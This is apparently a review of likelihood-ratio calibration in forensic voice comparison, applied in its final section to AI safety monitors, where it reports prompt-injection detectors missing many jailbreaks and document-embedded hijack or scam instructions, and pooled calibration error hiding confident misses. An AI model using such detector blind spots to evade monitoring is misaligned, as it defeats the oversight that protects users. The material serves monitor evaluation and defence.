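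A Tippett plot for a monitor would probably need a logarithmic vertical axis too. If a developer can tolerate false alarms on only one harmless prompt in a thousand, the part of the curve that matters is too close to the bottom of a plot with a linear axis to see.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual summary number in forensic voice comparison is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

$$C_{\text{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{\text{LR}_i}\right)+\frac1{N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}\log_2\!\left(1+\text{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

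The first sum runs over the $N_1$ true cases and the second over the $N_2$ false ones. Each case adds a penalty, which is small when the LR strongly favors the correct answer and grows without limit as the LR more strongly favors the wrong one. Suppose a monitor gives two harmful prompts LRs of 10 and 2, and two harmless prompts LRs of 0.1 and 5.

| Prompt | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 0.14 |
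| Harmful | 2 | 0.58 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | 5 | 2.58 |

The average penalty is 0.36 for the harmful prompts and 1.36 for the harmless ones, so the Cllr is 0.86. If the monitor had given the last prompt an LR of 1,000 instead of 5, the penalty for that prompt would be 9.97 and the Cllr would be 2.71. A monitor that reported an LR of 1 for every prompt would have a Cllr of 1, so this one confident mistake would make the monitor worse than having no monitor.

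The Cllr formula weights the two averages equally, however many cases each contains, which amounts to assuming even prior odds. Ferrer and colleagues also use a version for a prior probability of 1%, because same-speaker pairs are rare in many applications. Training their system on that version improved its results at the 1% prior without making the ordinary Cllr worse. Misuse may be much rarer still, so monitor developers have good reason to compute Cllr at a realistic base rate as well.

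A Cllr of 0.7 could come from a well-calibrated system that discriminates poorly or from one that discriminates well but produces badly scaled LRs. Morrison and colleagues use artificial data to illustrate improvements in both calibration and discrimination. In one system, the LRs are too high and too tightly bunched, and calibration lowers the Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698. Another calibrated system discriminates better and has a Cllr of 0.307. They recommend 1 as the acceptance threshold, but a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration.

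### Separating miscalibration from poor discrimination

To find out how much of the Cllr comes from miscalibration, researchers calculate the lowest Cllr they could get by changing the LRs without reversing the order of any two cases. They find the new LRs with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), which sorts the cases from lowest to highest LR and assigns 1 to each true case and 0 to each false one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the neighbours and gives them all their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Each final value is the share of true cases in its group. Converting that share to odds and dividing by the odds of a true case in the whole set gives the new LR.

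The four prompts above, in order of their LRs (0.1, 2, 5 and 10), get the values 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5. The new LRs are 0, 1, 1 and infinity, and the Cllr falls from 0.86 to a minimum of 0.50. The difference of 0.36 is the calibration loss, and the remaining 0.50 reflects imperfect ranking. In the version with the LR of 1,000, the harmless prompt outranks both harmful ones, which raises the minimum to 0.69. The calibration loss rises much more, to 2.02, because most of the increase in Cllr comes from the size of that LR.

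Monitors A and B ranked the 1,000 invented prompts identically, so they have the same minimum Cllr, 0.42. Monitor A's actual Cllr is also 0.42, while Monitor B's is 1.63. About three quarters of Monitor B's Cllr is miscalibration, which its developer could fix without retraining the monitor. Forensic researchers break down Cllr in the same way. Vergeer notes that an earlier system achieved a Cllr of 0.15 on glass fragments, 70% of which was miscalibration.

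The minimum Cllr is too low when there are few cases, because PAV fits its correction to the same cases used to measure the result, and only the order of the scores constrains that correction. In the four-prompt example, PAV treated two prompts as certain based on one observation each. Random scores show how large the effect can be. They contain no information, so their minimum Cllr should be 1, but for two harmful and two harmless prompts it averages 0.65 over the six equally likely orders.

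More data reduces the problem. Ferrer and colleagues compared PAV with a simple correction that can only shift and scale the log LRs. The two gave almost identical minimums on large test sets but differed by up to 20% on sets with only a few hundred same-speaker pairs, so the researchers used the simpler correction. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer ran an experiment with about 10 million test comparisons and found an average Cllr of 0.375 and an average minimum of 0.370, so hardly any of the Cllr came from miscalibration. A developer with a million harmless prompts and 50 genuine attacks still has a small set, because having so few attacks limits how precisely anyone can estimate the LRs.

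### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers more often check probabilities directly. A reliability diagram groups cases by reported probability and plots each group's harmful share against its average reported probability. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Monitor B's points all lie below it because all its probabilities are too high.

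The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share}_m-\text{average report}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The ECE is about 0.002 for Monitor A and 0.40 for Monitor B.

The result depends on how the analyst groups the reports. In a wide group, reports that are too high can cancel out others that are too low, which is one way a pooled ECE can hide confident misses. In a narrow group, chance alone pushes the observed share away from the reported probability. Ferrer and Ramos generated 400 cases whose reported probabilities were correct by construction, and the ECE still indicated a small calibration problem.

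A common variant for systems with many classes uses only the probability of the class the system rates most likely. Some researchers also apply it to two-class problems. For a monitor on mostly harmless traffic, it would mainly test how closely the monitor's confidence that prompts are harmless matches how often they are harmless.

### Calibration error and the quality of decisions

Ferrer and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers justify calibration by the need for good decisions but judge it with measures not designed to reflect decisions. They recommend proper scoring rules instead. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each reported probability once the truth is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probability always minimises the expected penalty.

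The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If a prompt has a true probability $p$ of being harmful and the monitor reports $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

The expected squared penalty has derivative $2(q-p)$ with respect to the reported probability $q$, so it is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability $p$. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, a monitor could minimise its expected penalty by reporting zero for every prompt with a true probability below 50%. The logarithmic penalty, $-\log$ of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, and Cllr is the average of this penalty at even prior odds.

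The table adds a third monitor to the earlier two, one that reports 0.10 for every prompt.

| Monitor | ECE | Brier score | Cllr | Minimum Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |

The useless monitor has the best ECE because ECE does not measure discrimination. Researchers usually add accuracy or AUROC to cover it, but Ferrer and Ramos object that two numbers leave no way to choose between a system with better calibration and one with better ranking. A proper scoring rule measures calibration and discrimination in a single number. In one of their comparisons, about 20% of an image classifier's logarithmic penalty came from miscalibration, yet its total penalty was still lower than that of a well-calibrated classifier (0.092 against 0.101, where 1 is the score of a system that ignores the image).

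ECE can also be small when a monitor greatly overstates the risk of a rare harm, because it measures the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor reports 0.002 for every prompt, which is twenty times too high. Its ECE is only 0.0019. But with the costs used earlier (\$5 to review a harmless prompt and \$5,000 for a missed attack), review is worthwhile whenever the odds of misuse exceed 1 in 1,000, so software that acts on the monitor's reports will send every prompt to a reviewer. That costs about \$5 per prompt, while reviewing none would cost an average of 50 cents.

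The Brier score does little better here, since it is only 4% worse than the score of a monitor that reports the correct 0.0001. The average logarithmic penalty is 2.6 times as high, and the Cllr is about 2.2. Ferrer and Ramos explain the difference by showing that each of these scoring rules averages the loss from decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score gives little weight to thresholds near 0 or 1, where the thresholds for rare and serious harms lie. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer the logarithmic penalty for high-stakes uses.

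Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures are useful only during development, to show whether a system needs a further calibration step. For this purpose, they would replace ECE with calibration loss, which is how much a proper score improves after adding such a step, preferably one trained on separate data. On one voice-comparison dataset, adding a calibration step cut the logarithmic penalty from nearly twice an uninformative system's penalty to less than 1% of it. Miscalibration therefore accounted for 99.6% of the original penalty, yet the ECE was below 0.09, and the variant based on the most likely class was below 0.02.

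This is a convincing case against choosing a monitor by its ECE. ECE still has some uses, because its units are easy to understand, many published results include it, and the reliability diagram behind it shows which reports are too high and which are too low. The diagram could help a reviewer decide how much to trust a report of 80%. Ferrer and Ramos also argue that reporting calibration has no practical point if nobody can change the system. This applies to few monitors, because a company that buys one can recalibrate its scores without access to its internals, and the calibration loss indicates whether recalibrating would be worth the effort.

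### Can anyone measure the calibration of an already calibrated system?

Morrison argues that in forensic casework, the gap between actual and minimum Cllr is not a meaningful measure of calibration if a practitioner has already calibrated the system with a simple model, such as one that only shifts and scales the log LRs. Computing minimum Cllr means applying PAV to the validation results, which fits a second, much more flexible correction to the same data used to test it. Morrison attributes the gap to overfitting and to chance differences between the calibration and validation data.

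To test this, Morrison drew 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source scores for calibration, and the same numbers again for validation, from the bell curves with averages of 3 and 6. Because the true distributions were known, Morrison could calculate the Cllr of a perfectly calibrated system, which was 0.240. Over 10,000 repetitions, the Cllr of systems calibrated with a simple model centred on this value, while the minimum Cllr after PAV was usually well below it. The PAV-corrected LRs were therefore further from the truth than the original ones. When Morrison used a simple model for the second correction as well, the difference in Cllr before and after that correction scattered almost evenly around zero, as expected from chance alone.

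A second set of simulations used populations whose LRs were all perfectly calibrated but separated the two kinds of pair to different degrees. A good measure of calibration should have given similar results for all of them, but the median gap between actual and minimum Cllr varied 27-fold. An alternative, devPAV, which is the average distance between the PAV correction and the line of perfect calibration, varied fivefold. Morrison admits that the comparison may be somewhat unfair because the widest separation was extreme.

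Morrison also thinks courts do not need such a measure. A Cllr above 1 or a Tippett plot would reveal gross miscalibration, and otherwise the court should ask whether the practitioner used a suitable calibration model and suitable data. In one English case, the recordings were of speakers with West Yorkshire accents in a bugged car, but the calibration data were high-quality recordings of standard southern English. If a practitioner picks the validation data by the same mistaken criteria, every measure computed from them will be misleading, and nothing in the results will show this.

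The simulations are strong evidence against using PAV-based measures on small sets, but they do not rule out measuring calibration altogether. Morrison exempts research, development and the choice between systems, and the argument does not cover uncalibrated systems, which include many AI monitors. Ferrer and Ramos also train the second correction on separate data, which removes the bias from testing it on the cases used to fit it, although chance variation remains. A developer can therefore use calibration loss to decide whether a raw monitor needs calibrating, and should expect small, noisy values afterwards. The point about unsuitable data applies fully to monitors, because a monitor can have a calibration loss near zero on last year's prompts and still be severely miscalibrated on today's.

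## How does forensic speech science handle a change of recording channel?

A forensic practitioner cannot choose the microphone, room or telephone network an offender uses, and these usually differ from those used to build the comparison system. The standard approach is to leave the system unchanged and use recordings made in conditions like those of the case to recalculate how its scores convert to likelihood ratios (LRs). This works well if such recordings exist. Much of the research since 2014 deals with situations where the conditions are unknown in advance or suitable recordings are unavailable.

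### What a channel does to a voice

A traditional landline carries frequencies from about 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz loses its lowest component, and an "s" loses much of its hiss, which is mostly above 3.4 kHz. Mobile networks and file formats such as MP3 compress the sound, discarding some detail and distorting the rest. Background noise covers the quieter parts of speech, and people also talk differently in noisy places. In a room with hard walls, the echo of one sound overlaps the next.

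Some of these effects are fairly easy to reduce. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison*, explain that a landline or a microphone acts as a filter that stays the same throughout a recording. The filter multiplies the strength of each frequency by a fixed amount, and on a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition:

$$\log |Y_t(f)| = \log |S_t(f)| + \log |H(f)|$$

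Here $S_t(f)$ is the speech at time $t$ and frequency $f$, $H(f)$ is the filter, and $Y_t(f)$ is the recorded signal. Subtracting the recording's average over time from every measurement removes $H(f)$, but it also removes the speaker's own average spectrum, which helps to tell people apart. The subtraction therefore tends to help when the two recordings came through different channels and to hurt when they came through the same one. It does little about noise, which adds to the speech instead of multiplying it. Engineers also train neural networks on copies of recordings with added noise, echo and compression, so that the networks become less sensitive to such differences, but these methods may not remove the whole effect.

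The remaining channel effects alter the score. In many systems, the score depends on how much better the questioned voice fits the known speaker than it fits speakers in general. Suppose the questioned call and the known recording both came through a telephone, but the sample of other speakers was recorded in a studio. The call will then fit the known recording partly because both came through a telephone, so scores will rise whether or not the suspect made the call. If only the call came through a telephone, scores will tend to fall.

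Short recordings cause a different problem. Five seconds of speech gives about 500 measurements of the spectrum, compared with 4,600 for 46 seconds, and covers fewer of the sounds a person makes. The system's summary of the voice then depends more on which words the person said. A high score from two short recordings is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from two long ones.

### Ranking survives better than calibration

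Ferrer and colleagues (2021) report that speaker verification systems usually still separate same-speaker from different-speaker pairs reasonably well in conditions they were not trained on. But the scores shift and stretch, so a threshold carried over from the old conditions can produce worse decisions than guessing.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose same-speaker pairs score 0.5 on average, different-speaker pairs score −1.5, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An investigator compares 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are from the same speaker, and treats false matches and missed matches as equally bad. The best threshold is then about 1.8. A new recording channel then adds 2 to every score.

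| | Old channel | New channel, old threshold | New channel, threshold raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-speaker pairs missed (of 100) | 90 | 24 | 90 |
| Different-speaker pairs accepted (of 9,900) | 5 | 962 | 5 |
| Total errors | 95 | 986 | 95 |

Someone who declared every pair to be from different speakers without listening to the recordings would make 100 errors. The new channel has not changed how the pairs rank, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But if the investigator keeps converting scores into likelihood ratios (LRs) the old way, Cllr, the average penalty for misleading LRs, rises from about 0.5 to about 1.7.

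Calibration can fail almost as badly on real recordings. In *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues (2019) tested two systems on recordings that the FBI had assembled for calibration research. On Arabic speech from studio microphones, the better system had an equal error rate of 0.21%, so it ranked pairs almost perfectly. Its Cllr was 0.02 when the researchers calibrated it on matching recordings, but rose to 0.90 when they used a collection in which 96% of the recordings came from telephones. A Cllr of 0.90 is hardly better than reporting an LR of 1 for every pair.

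More accurate systems can have the same problem. McLaren, Castan and colleagues (2016), in *On the Issue of Calibration in DNN-Based Speaker Recognition Systems*, found that some early neural systems performed extremely well in conditions close to their development data but were poorly calibrated elsewhere. They traced part of the miscalibration to one set of neural features, and improved calibration by using those features only to line up the recordings, not to compute the rest of the statistics.

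However, ranking can also get worse when recording conditions change. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tested twelve speaker-recognition models on acted emotional speech. The average AUROC was 0.951 when both recordings were neutral and 0.856 when one was neutral and the other sad. Mismatch explains only part of that drop, because the average was 0.881 when both recordings were sad. Some conditions remove or disguise information about the speaker, and converting the scores afterwards cannot restore it.

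### Calibrating on matching recordings

The usual conversion is a straight line:

$$\log \text{LR} = a \times \text{score} + b$$

The slope $a$ corrects the scale and the offset $b$ corrects the shift. In the invented example, the right line for the old channel is $2 \times \text{score} + 1$, so a score of 0.5 gives an LR of 7.4 in favour of the same speaker. For the new channel, the right line is $2 \times \text{score} - 3$, so the same score gives an LR of 7.4 in favour of different speakers.

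Practitioners find $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression. They run the system on many pairs of recordings, each known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers, and choose the line that minimises the average logarithmic penalty, weighting the two kinds of pair to reflect a chosen prior. Morrison and colleagues specify that one recording in each pair should have the conditions of the known recording in the case, and the other those of the questioned recording. The speakers should come from the relevant population, and the pairs should be separate from the data used to train the rest of the system.

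The method needs far less data than building a new system would, because the line has only two parameters, while one older type of speaker model has about 87,000. A practitioner who has no recordings from the right kind of call may be able to simulate them by passing clean speech through the same telephone compression and adding suitable noise.

With good data, a correction as simple as logistic regression can greatly reduce Cllr. *AMECxSV* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a system that compares voices across 39 languages. Cllr fell from 0.90 to 0.14, while the equal error rate stayed at 3.60%. The more flexible PAV correction reached the same Cllr. But on a measure of decision costs for a prior of 1 in 1,000, the raw scores had 1.00, PAV 0.97 and logistic regression 0.73. Two methods with equal Cllr may therefore perform quite differently when the event of interest is rare.

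The correction is much less effective when the new data differ from the calibration data. *WeDefense* (2026) presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, a related task that uses the same kind of scores. After calibration by logistic regression on a development set, one of its detectors had a Cllr of 0.076 on that set but 0.564 on the evaluation set. The first figure is somewhat optimistic because the calibration was fitted to the same data. Calibration still helped, since the detector's Cllr on the evaluation set was 1.279 without it, which is worse than having no detector.

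Forensic linguists, who use the same regression to compare the authorship of texts, also have to match conditions, because people write differently in different contexts. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), perfectly matched texts can be hard to obtain, so the linguist has to decide which data to use and how much.

A straight line is exactly right if the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and real scores often don't. A later alternative, bi-Gaussianized calibration, allows the line to bend. It relies on the fact, described earlier, that the equal error rate $E$ determines both distributions of a calibrated system if its log LRs are normally distributed:

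$$\sigma = -2\,\Phi^{-1}(E),\qquad \text{means}=\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of both curves and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An equal error rate of 6.7% gives a standard deviation of 3 and means of −4.5 and 4.5. The practitioner pools the calibration scores, giving the two kinds of pair equal total weight, and matches the pool's percentiles to those of an equal mixture of the two target curves. For example, a score that exceeds 90% of the pool becomes the log LR that exceeds 90% of the mixture. Other versions of the method derive $\sigma$ from Cllr instead of the equal error rate.

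On real voice scores, bi-Gaussianized calibration and logistic regression produce almost the same Cllr, but bi-Gaussianized calibration brings the likelihood ratios closer to the pattern expected of a calibrated system. Both methods use the same training pairs, so neither helps if the channel used to record those pairs doesn't match the one in the case.

### A separate calibration for every comparison

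An investigator searching thousands of intercepted calls can't pick calibration data by hand for each one. One option is to pool recordings from many conditions and fit a single global line, but that line will be a compromise that may suit none of them. McLaren, Lawson and colleagues (2014), in *Trial-Based Calibration for Speaker Recognition in Unseen Conditions*, instead automated what a forensic expert does. Their method waits until it has both recordings, looks for calibration recordings made in similar conditions, and fits a new line for that comparison alone. (Speaker-recognition researchers call each comparison a trial.)

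Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues improved the search and added the option of giving no result. Their version works as follows.

1. A separate model measures how similar the conditions of two recordings are. Its training data carry labels for features such as language, microphone and type of noise, and its output is itself a log LR, for "same condition" against "different condition".
2. The software selects the calibration recordings most similar to the known recording and, separately, those most similar to the questioned one. It pairs every recording in one group with every recording in the other. It stops adding recordings once it has about 100 same-speaker pairs, and never uses any whose similarity falls below a minimum.
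3. If it finds fewer than 20 same-speaker pairs, it returns no LR.
4. Otherwise it fits a line by logistic regression, with a penalty for straying from the global line.

With $a_0$ and $b_0$ as the global slope and offset, the penalty is

$$\lambda L_0\left[\frac{(a-a_0)^2}{a_0^2}+\frac{(b-b_0)^2}{b_0^2}\right]$$

where $L_0$ is the logarithmic penalty of the global line on the selected pairs and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to pull towards it. The researchers chose a $\lambda$ of 0.05. A line fitted to a few dozen pairs could otherwise be badly off by chance, so the penalty allows the software to use fewer and better-matched pairs.

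The similarity model has to measure how similar the recording conditions are, regardless of the voices. If it also matched voices, it would select two groups with hardly any speakers in common when the two people being compared sound very different. It would then find few same-speaker pairs and give no result for some of the easiest comparisons.

The researchers calculated the percentage by which each method's Cllr exceeded the Cllr from calibration on held-out recordings that exactly matched the test condition. The calibration loss described earlier instead uses the lowest Cllr obtainable on the test data as its baseline. The researchers preferred the matched baseline because a practitioner could achieve it.

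The development tests covered seven conditions, including mobile calls, Australian interviews, and the same interviews with added noise, echo or telephone compression. With a single global calibration line, the average loss was 32%. The loss was worst for the unaltered interviews, at about 152%, which raised Cllr from 0.12 to roughly 0.30. Those LRs were still informative but much poorer than they needed to be. Trial-based calibration reduced the average loss to 2% or less.

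On the FBI data, with other FBI recordings available for calibration, trial-based calibration cut the average loss from 92% to about 10% for the system used in development, and from 153% to 11% for the better system. The 92% is almost entirely due to one condition, the Arabic studio recordings, where the global line had a loss of 802%. Matched calibration gave a Cllr of only 0.034 there, so even a modest absolute error becomes a very large percentage. In the other nine conditions the average loss fell from about 13% to 6%, and in three of them trial-based calibration was slightly worse than the global line. The method mainly prevents occasional large failures and improves ordinary cases only a little.

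The option of giving no result matters most when the calibration set contains nothing suitable. To test this case, the researchers calibrated each development condition using only the sets of recordings that had led to a loss above 50% on it. When the software had to calibrate every comparison, the average result was no better than with the global line. When it could reject comparisons that fell below a minimum similarity, it rejected 82% of them, compared with 16% when matching data were available. A user would therefore avoid most of the unusable comparisons but lose about one in six of the usable ones.

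The reject option failed on the Australian interviews, however. The software accepted 87% of those comparisons even without matching data, and their loss exceeded 100%. It also did poorly on the FBI's Arabic studio recordings when the calibration data came from the mostly telephone collection. The software rejected only 17% of these comparisons, compared with 29% overall, although their calibration was by far the worst. Both sets are unusually clean, and the researchers suspect that the similarity model had learned mainly from degraded recordings and so had little basis for telling clean ones apart. A reject option therefore depends on its measure of similarity, which may itself fail in unfamiliar conditions.

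### Conditions inside the system

Fitting a new line for every comparison takes a lot of computation. Ferrer and McLaren (2020), in *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions*, built a system that computes the line's slope and offset directly from the two recordings. They report that it outperformed trial-based calibration and ran several orders of magnitude faster. But their system did not yet have a reject option, so they made trial-based calibration score every pair. The comparison therefore leaves out one of the older method's main advantages, its ability to decline to score a pair.

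The 2021 system that Ferrer and colleagues developed from it starts with an embedding, a list of about 500 numbers in which a neural network summarises a recording. One branch of the system compares the two embeddings to produce a score. Another reduces each embedding to six numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that describe the recording's conditions. The slope is then

$$a = 2z_1^\top \Lambda z_2 + z_1^\top \Gamma z_1 + z_2^\top \Gamma z_2 + (z_1+z_2)^\top c + k$$

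and the offset has the same form with its own parameters. The first term captures how the two recordings' conditions combine, the next three capture the effect of each recording separately, and $k$ is a constant. Before training, every parameter except $k$ is zero, so the system begins with an ordinary fixed line and learns when to depart from it. An earlier stage of the same form corrects for the length of the recordings. As one would hope, it learned to use steeper slopes for longer recordings.

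The researchers train the scoring and calibration stages together, using only labels for who is speaking and which recordings come from the same session. The system learns which features of the sound should alter the conversion, so nobody has to label the conditions. Joint training was essential. When the researchers froze the scoring stage and trained only the calibration stage, making calibration depend on conditions brought no consistent gain.

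The system beat the standard one on every evaluation dataset, reducing Cllr by up to 85%. Unlike the standard system's, its Cllr stayed below 1 throughout. The stage that corrects for length adds just 20 parameters to about 334,000 but accounts for most of the improvement in most of the FBI conditions. The full system takes about 2.4 times as long to run as the standard one. In some conditions a fairly large gap remained between actual and minimum Cllr, and the researchers accept that no training set can cover everything a system will encounter.

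Choosing which version of the system to keep was the hardest part. The researchers checked performance repeatedly during training. On new speakers in familiar conditions, Cllr fell and then settled. In two sets of recordings from unfamiliar conditions, it swung widely from one small batch of training examples to the next, even though minimum Cllr barely changed. Each parameter update shifted and stretched all the scores in a set together, which preserved their order but spoiled their calibration, so a ranking measure such as AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

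Versions chosen for their results in familiar conditions performed extremely poorly in unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore picked the version with the best average across both, and ran the final evaluation on datasets they had not used to choose it. When they added the two unfamiliar sets to the training data, results on the evaluation data got worse. With so few unfamiliar conditions available, these recordings were more useful for choosing between versions than for training.

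Score normalisation, a popular alternative, confirmed that results on matched data can reveal little about performance in other conditions. It compares each recording with a large group of other speakers and rescales its score by the mean and spread of the results. It improved both ranking and calibration on data similar to the training data, but its calibration failed in unfamiliar conditions.

Work from 2026 mostly gives the calibration step explicit information about the recordings. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026), an entry to a competition in comparing voices across languages, adds duration, speech-to-noise ratio and the length of the embedding vectors to a logistic regression. Wei and colleagues combine the scores of six systems in a small neural network that also receives the durations and whether the two recordings are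 in the same language. This extra information lowered the equal error rate from 2.15% to 1.85% and Cllr from 0.09 to 0.07. Shuffling it between comparisons removed the gain, so the improvement did not come merely from having a larger network. However, the test speakers came from the same collection as the calibration speakers, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar channels.

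Their system also withholds a decision unless its calibrated probability is close enough to 0 or 1. On the 80% of comparisons it decided, the equal error rate was 0.10%. Trial-based calibration has a different safeguard, giving no result when it lacks suitable calibration data, however extreme the score. If an unfamiliar channel pushed a different-speaker pair to a very high score, the probability would be close to 1 and their system would wrongly decide that the speakers were the same.

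### A test under casework conditions

All these methods still need testing on recordings like those in the case. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends that the tests cover discrimination and calibration, and reflect relevant differences in channel, language, duration, speaking style and recording quality. The shared benchmark forensic_eval_01 does this for one real case, in which the questioned recording was a landline call to a call centre and the known recording was a police interview. Its organisers took clean recordings of people performing similar tasks, then added office chatter, typing and telephone distortion to the simulated calls, and echo and ventilation noise to the simulated interviews.

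*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Sigona and Grimaldi, 2023) tests a publicly available neural network on the benchmark. The test compared 46-second calls with interviews of about two minutes, in 111 same-speaker and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. The simplest version of the system did not use the benchmark's 423 training recordings and had a Cllr of 0.258. The best version adjusted each embedding using the 100 training recordings most similar to it, which lowered Cllr to 0.089. The oldest commercial system in the paper's comparison had a Cllr of 0.593.

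The matching recordings improved the ranking as well as the calibration. Minimum Cllr fell from 0.189 to 0.065, which accounts for almost three quarters of the improvement. The adjustment resembles the score normalisation that failed in unfamiliar conditions in the 2021 experiments, but here the comparison group came from the right channels. Even the simplest version had some matching data, because Sigona and Grimaldi calibrated every version on scores from the benchmark's own test recordings, leaving out the speakers in each comparison. The figure of 0.258 therefore doesn't show how the network would perform if it were calibrated on data from elsewhere.

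The best version was also the least consistent. When Sigona and Grimaldi compared one call with several interviews of the same person, the 95% interval for the LR extended by a factor of about 7 in each direction for the simplest version and about 340 for the best. An LR of 1,000 from the best version could therefore have been anywhere from about 3 to 340,000 with another interview. Some increase is natural, because a system that separates speakers better gives more extreme LRs, which have more room to vary. But a court would hear only one LR, and it could learn little from a low average penalty about how much that LR depends on which interview the police recorded.

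## Do AI safety monitors stay calibrated when the traffic changes?

Monitors usually don't stay calibrated when the traffic changes, judging by the few studies that have checked. Most tests on unfamiliar data instead measure how well a monitor's scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, or how many errors it makes at a threshold chosen on older data. A ranking measure such as AUROC cannot detect miscalibration. Error rates at an old threshold can get worse because of either miscalibration or poorer ranking, so evaluators need both measurements to tell which has happened.

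### Prompt-injection detectors with frozen thresholds

Biswas took both measurements for three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on a public benchmark and kept it for every test. The benchmark's attacks were direct injections, typed as prompts. Another set contained jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Two more contained short emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In one, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation, and in the other it hijacked the task, for example by making the model reply in emoji. The last set contained harmless prompts full of words typical of injections.

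The table gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Test set | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard, 86M | Prompt Guard, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (used to set the threshold) | 55 / 1 | 53 / 1 | 84 / 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 14 / 1 | 1 / 17 | 8 / 20 |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65 / 40 | 22 / 15 | 90 / 3 |
| Hijacks in documents | 69 / 40 | 69 / 15 | 97 / 3 |
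| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46 | – / 19 | – / 13 |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The change in traffic does not fully explain these rates, because the detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the benchmark used to set their thresholds. The false-positive rate also changed. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless text.

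Many of the missed attacks were real threats. Biswas ran the document injections on two small language models, and a little over 40% of them worked. The injections the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught.

The size of the shift did not predict how much worse the detectors performed. A separate classifier could distinguish the benchmark's attacks from those in each of the other sets almost perfectly, including both the jailbreaks, which the detectors handled well, and the hijacks, which they handled poorly.

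### What is a low score worth?

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. This measure, severity, is one minus the detector's score, averaged over all missed attacks. It was at least 0.99 in every set with enough misses to average, whatever the miss rate.

The low thresholds guarantee most of this high severity. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than about 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, at 0.001 to 0.007 on average. But severity was also about 0.99 in an early version of the test that wrongly counted harmless instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, as attacks.

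High severity does not prove miscalibration either. If the harmless counts in the invented table of 1,000 prompts were 100 times larger, a monitor that reported the correct probability for each band would be perfectly calibrated. If it flagged only the high band, it would miss 20 attacks to which it gave a probability of 0.3% and 10 to which it gave 0.01%, so its severity would be 0.998. When attacks are rare, a calibrated monitor has to give very low probabilities to most of the attacks it misses.

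The likelihood ratio (LR) of a pass is more informative. It is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that pass, and it shows how much a pass should change the odds of an attack. For the larger Prompt Guard on the scam documents, it is 0.217/0.855, or 0.25, so a pass cuts the odds to a quarter. On the hijack documents it is 0.81, so a pass lowers the odds by only 19%. For ProtectAI's detector it is 1.15, so a document that passes is slightly more likely to contain a hijack than one picked at random. An application that treats a score of 0.001 as near-proof of safety is relying almost entirely on hijacks being rare.

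### How the pooled error hides missed attacks

Developers who check calibration usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Biswas proves that the ECE can be close to zero for a detector that confidently misses every attack.

Suppose a detector gives $m$ attacks a score of at most $e$, a small number, among $N$ texts in all. ECE weights the gap in each score group by the group's share of the texts. One extra attack in a group of $n_b$ texts changes the group's observed share of attacks by $1/n_b$, so it adds at most

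$$\frac{n_b}{N}\times\frac{1}{n_b}=\frac{1}{N}$$

to the ECE. Together the $m$ attacks add at most $m/N$. Ten confident misses in a million prompts can therefore raise the ECE by no more than 0.00001, while their severity is still at least $1-e$.

The larger Prompt Guard came close to this situation on the scam documents. Its pooled ECE was 0.062, which would pass many audits, but its average score on the attacks alone was 0.093, which Biswas reports as an attack-only calibration error of 0.907. Because attacks made up 60 of the 838 documents, that error could add only about 0.065 to the pooled ECE.

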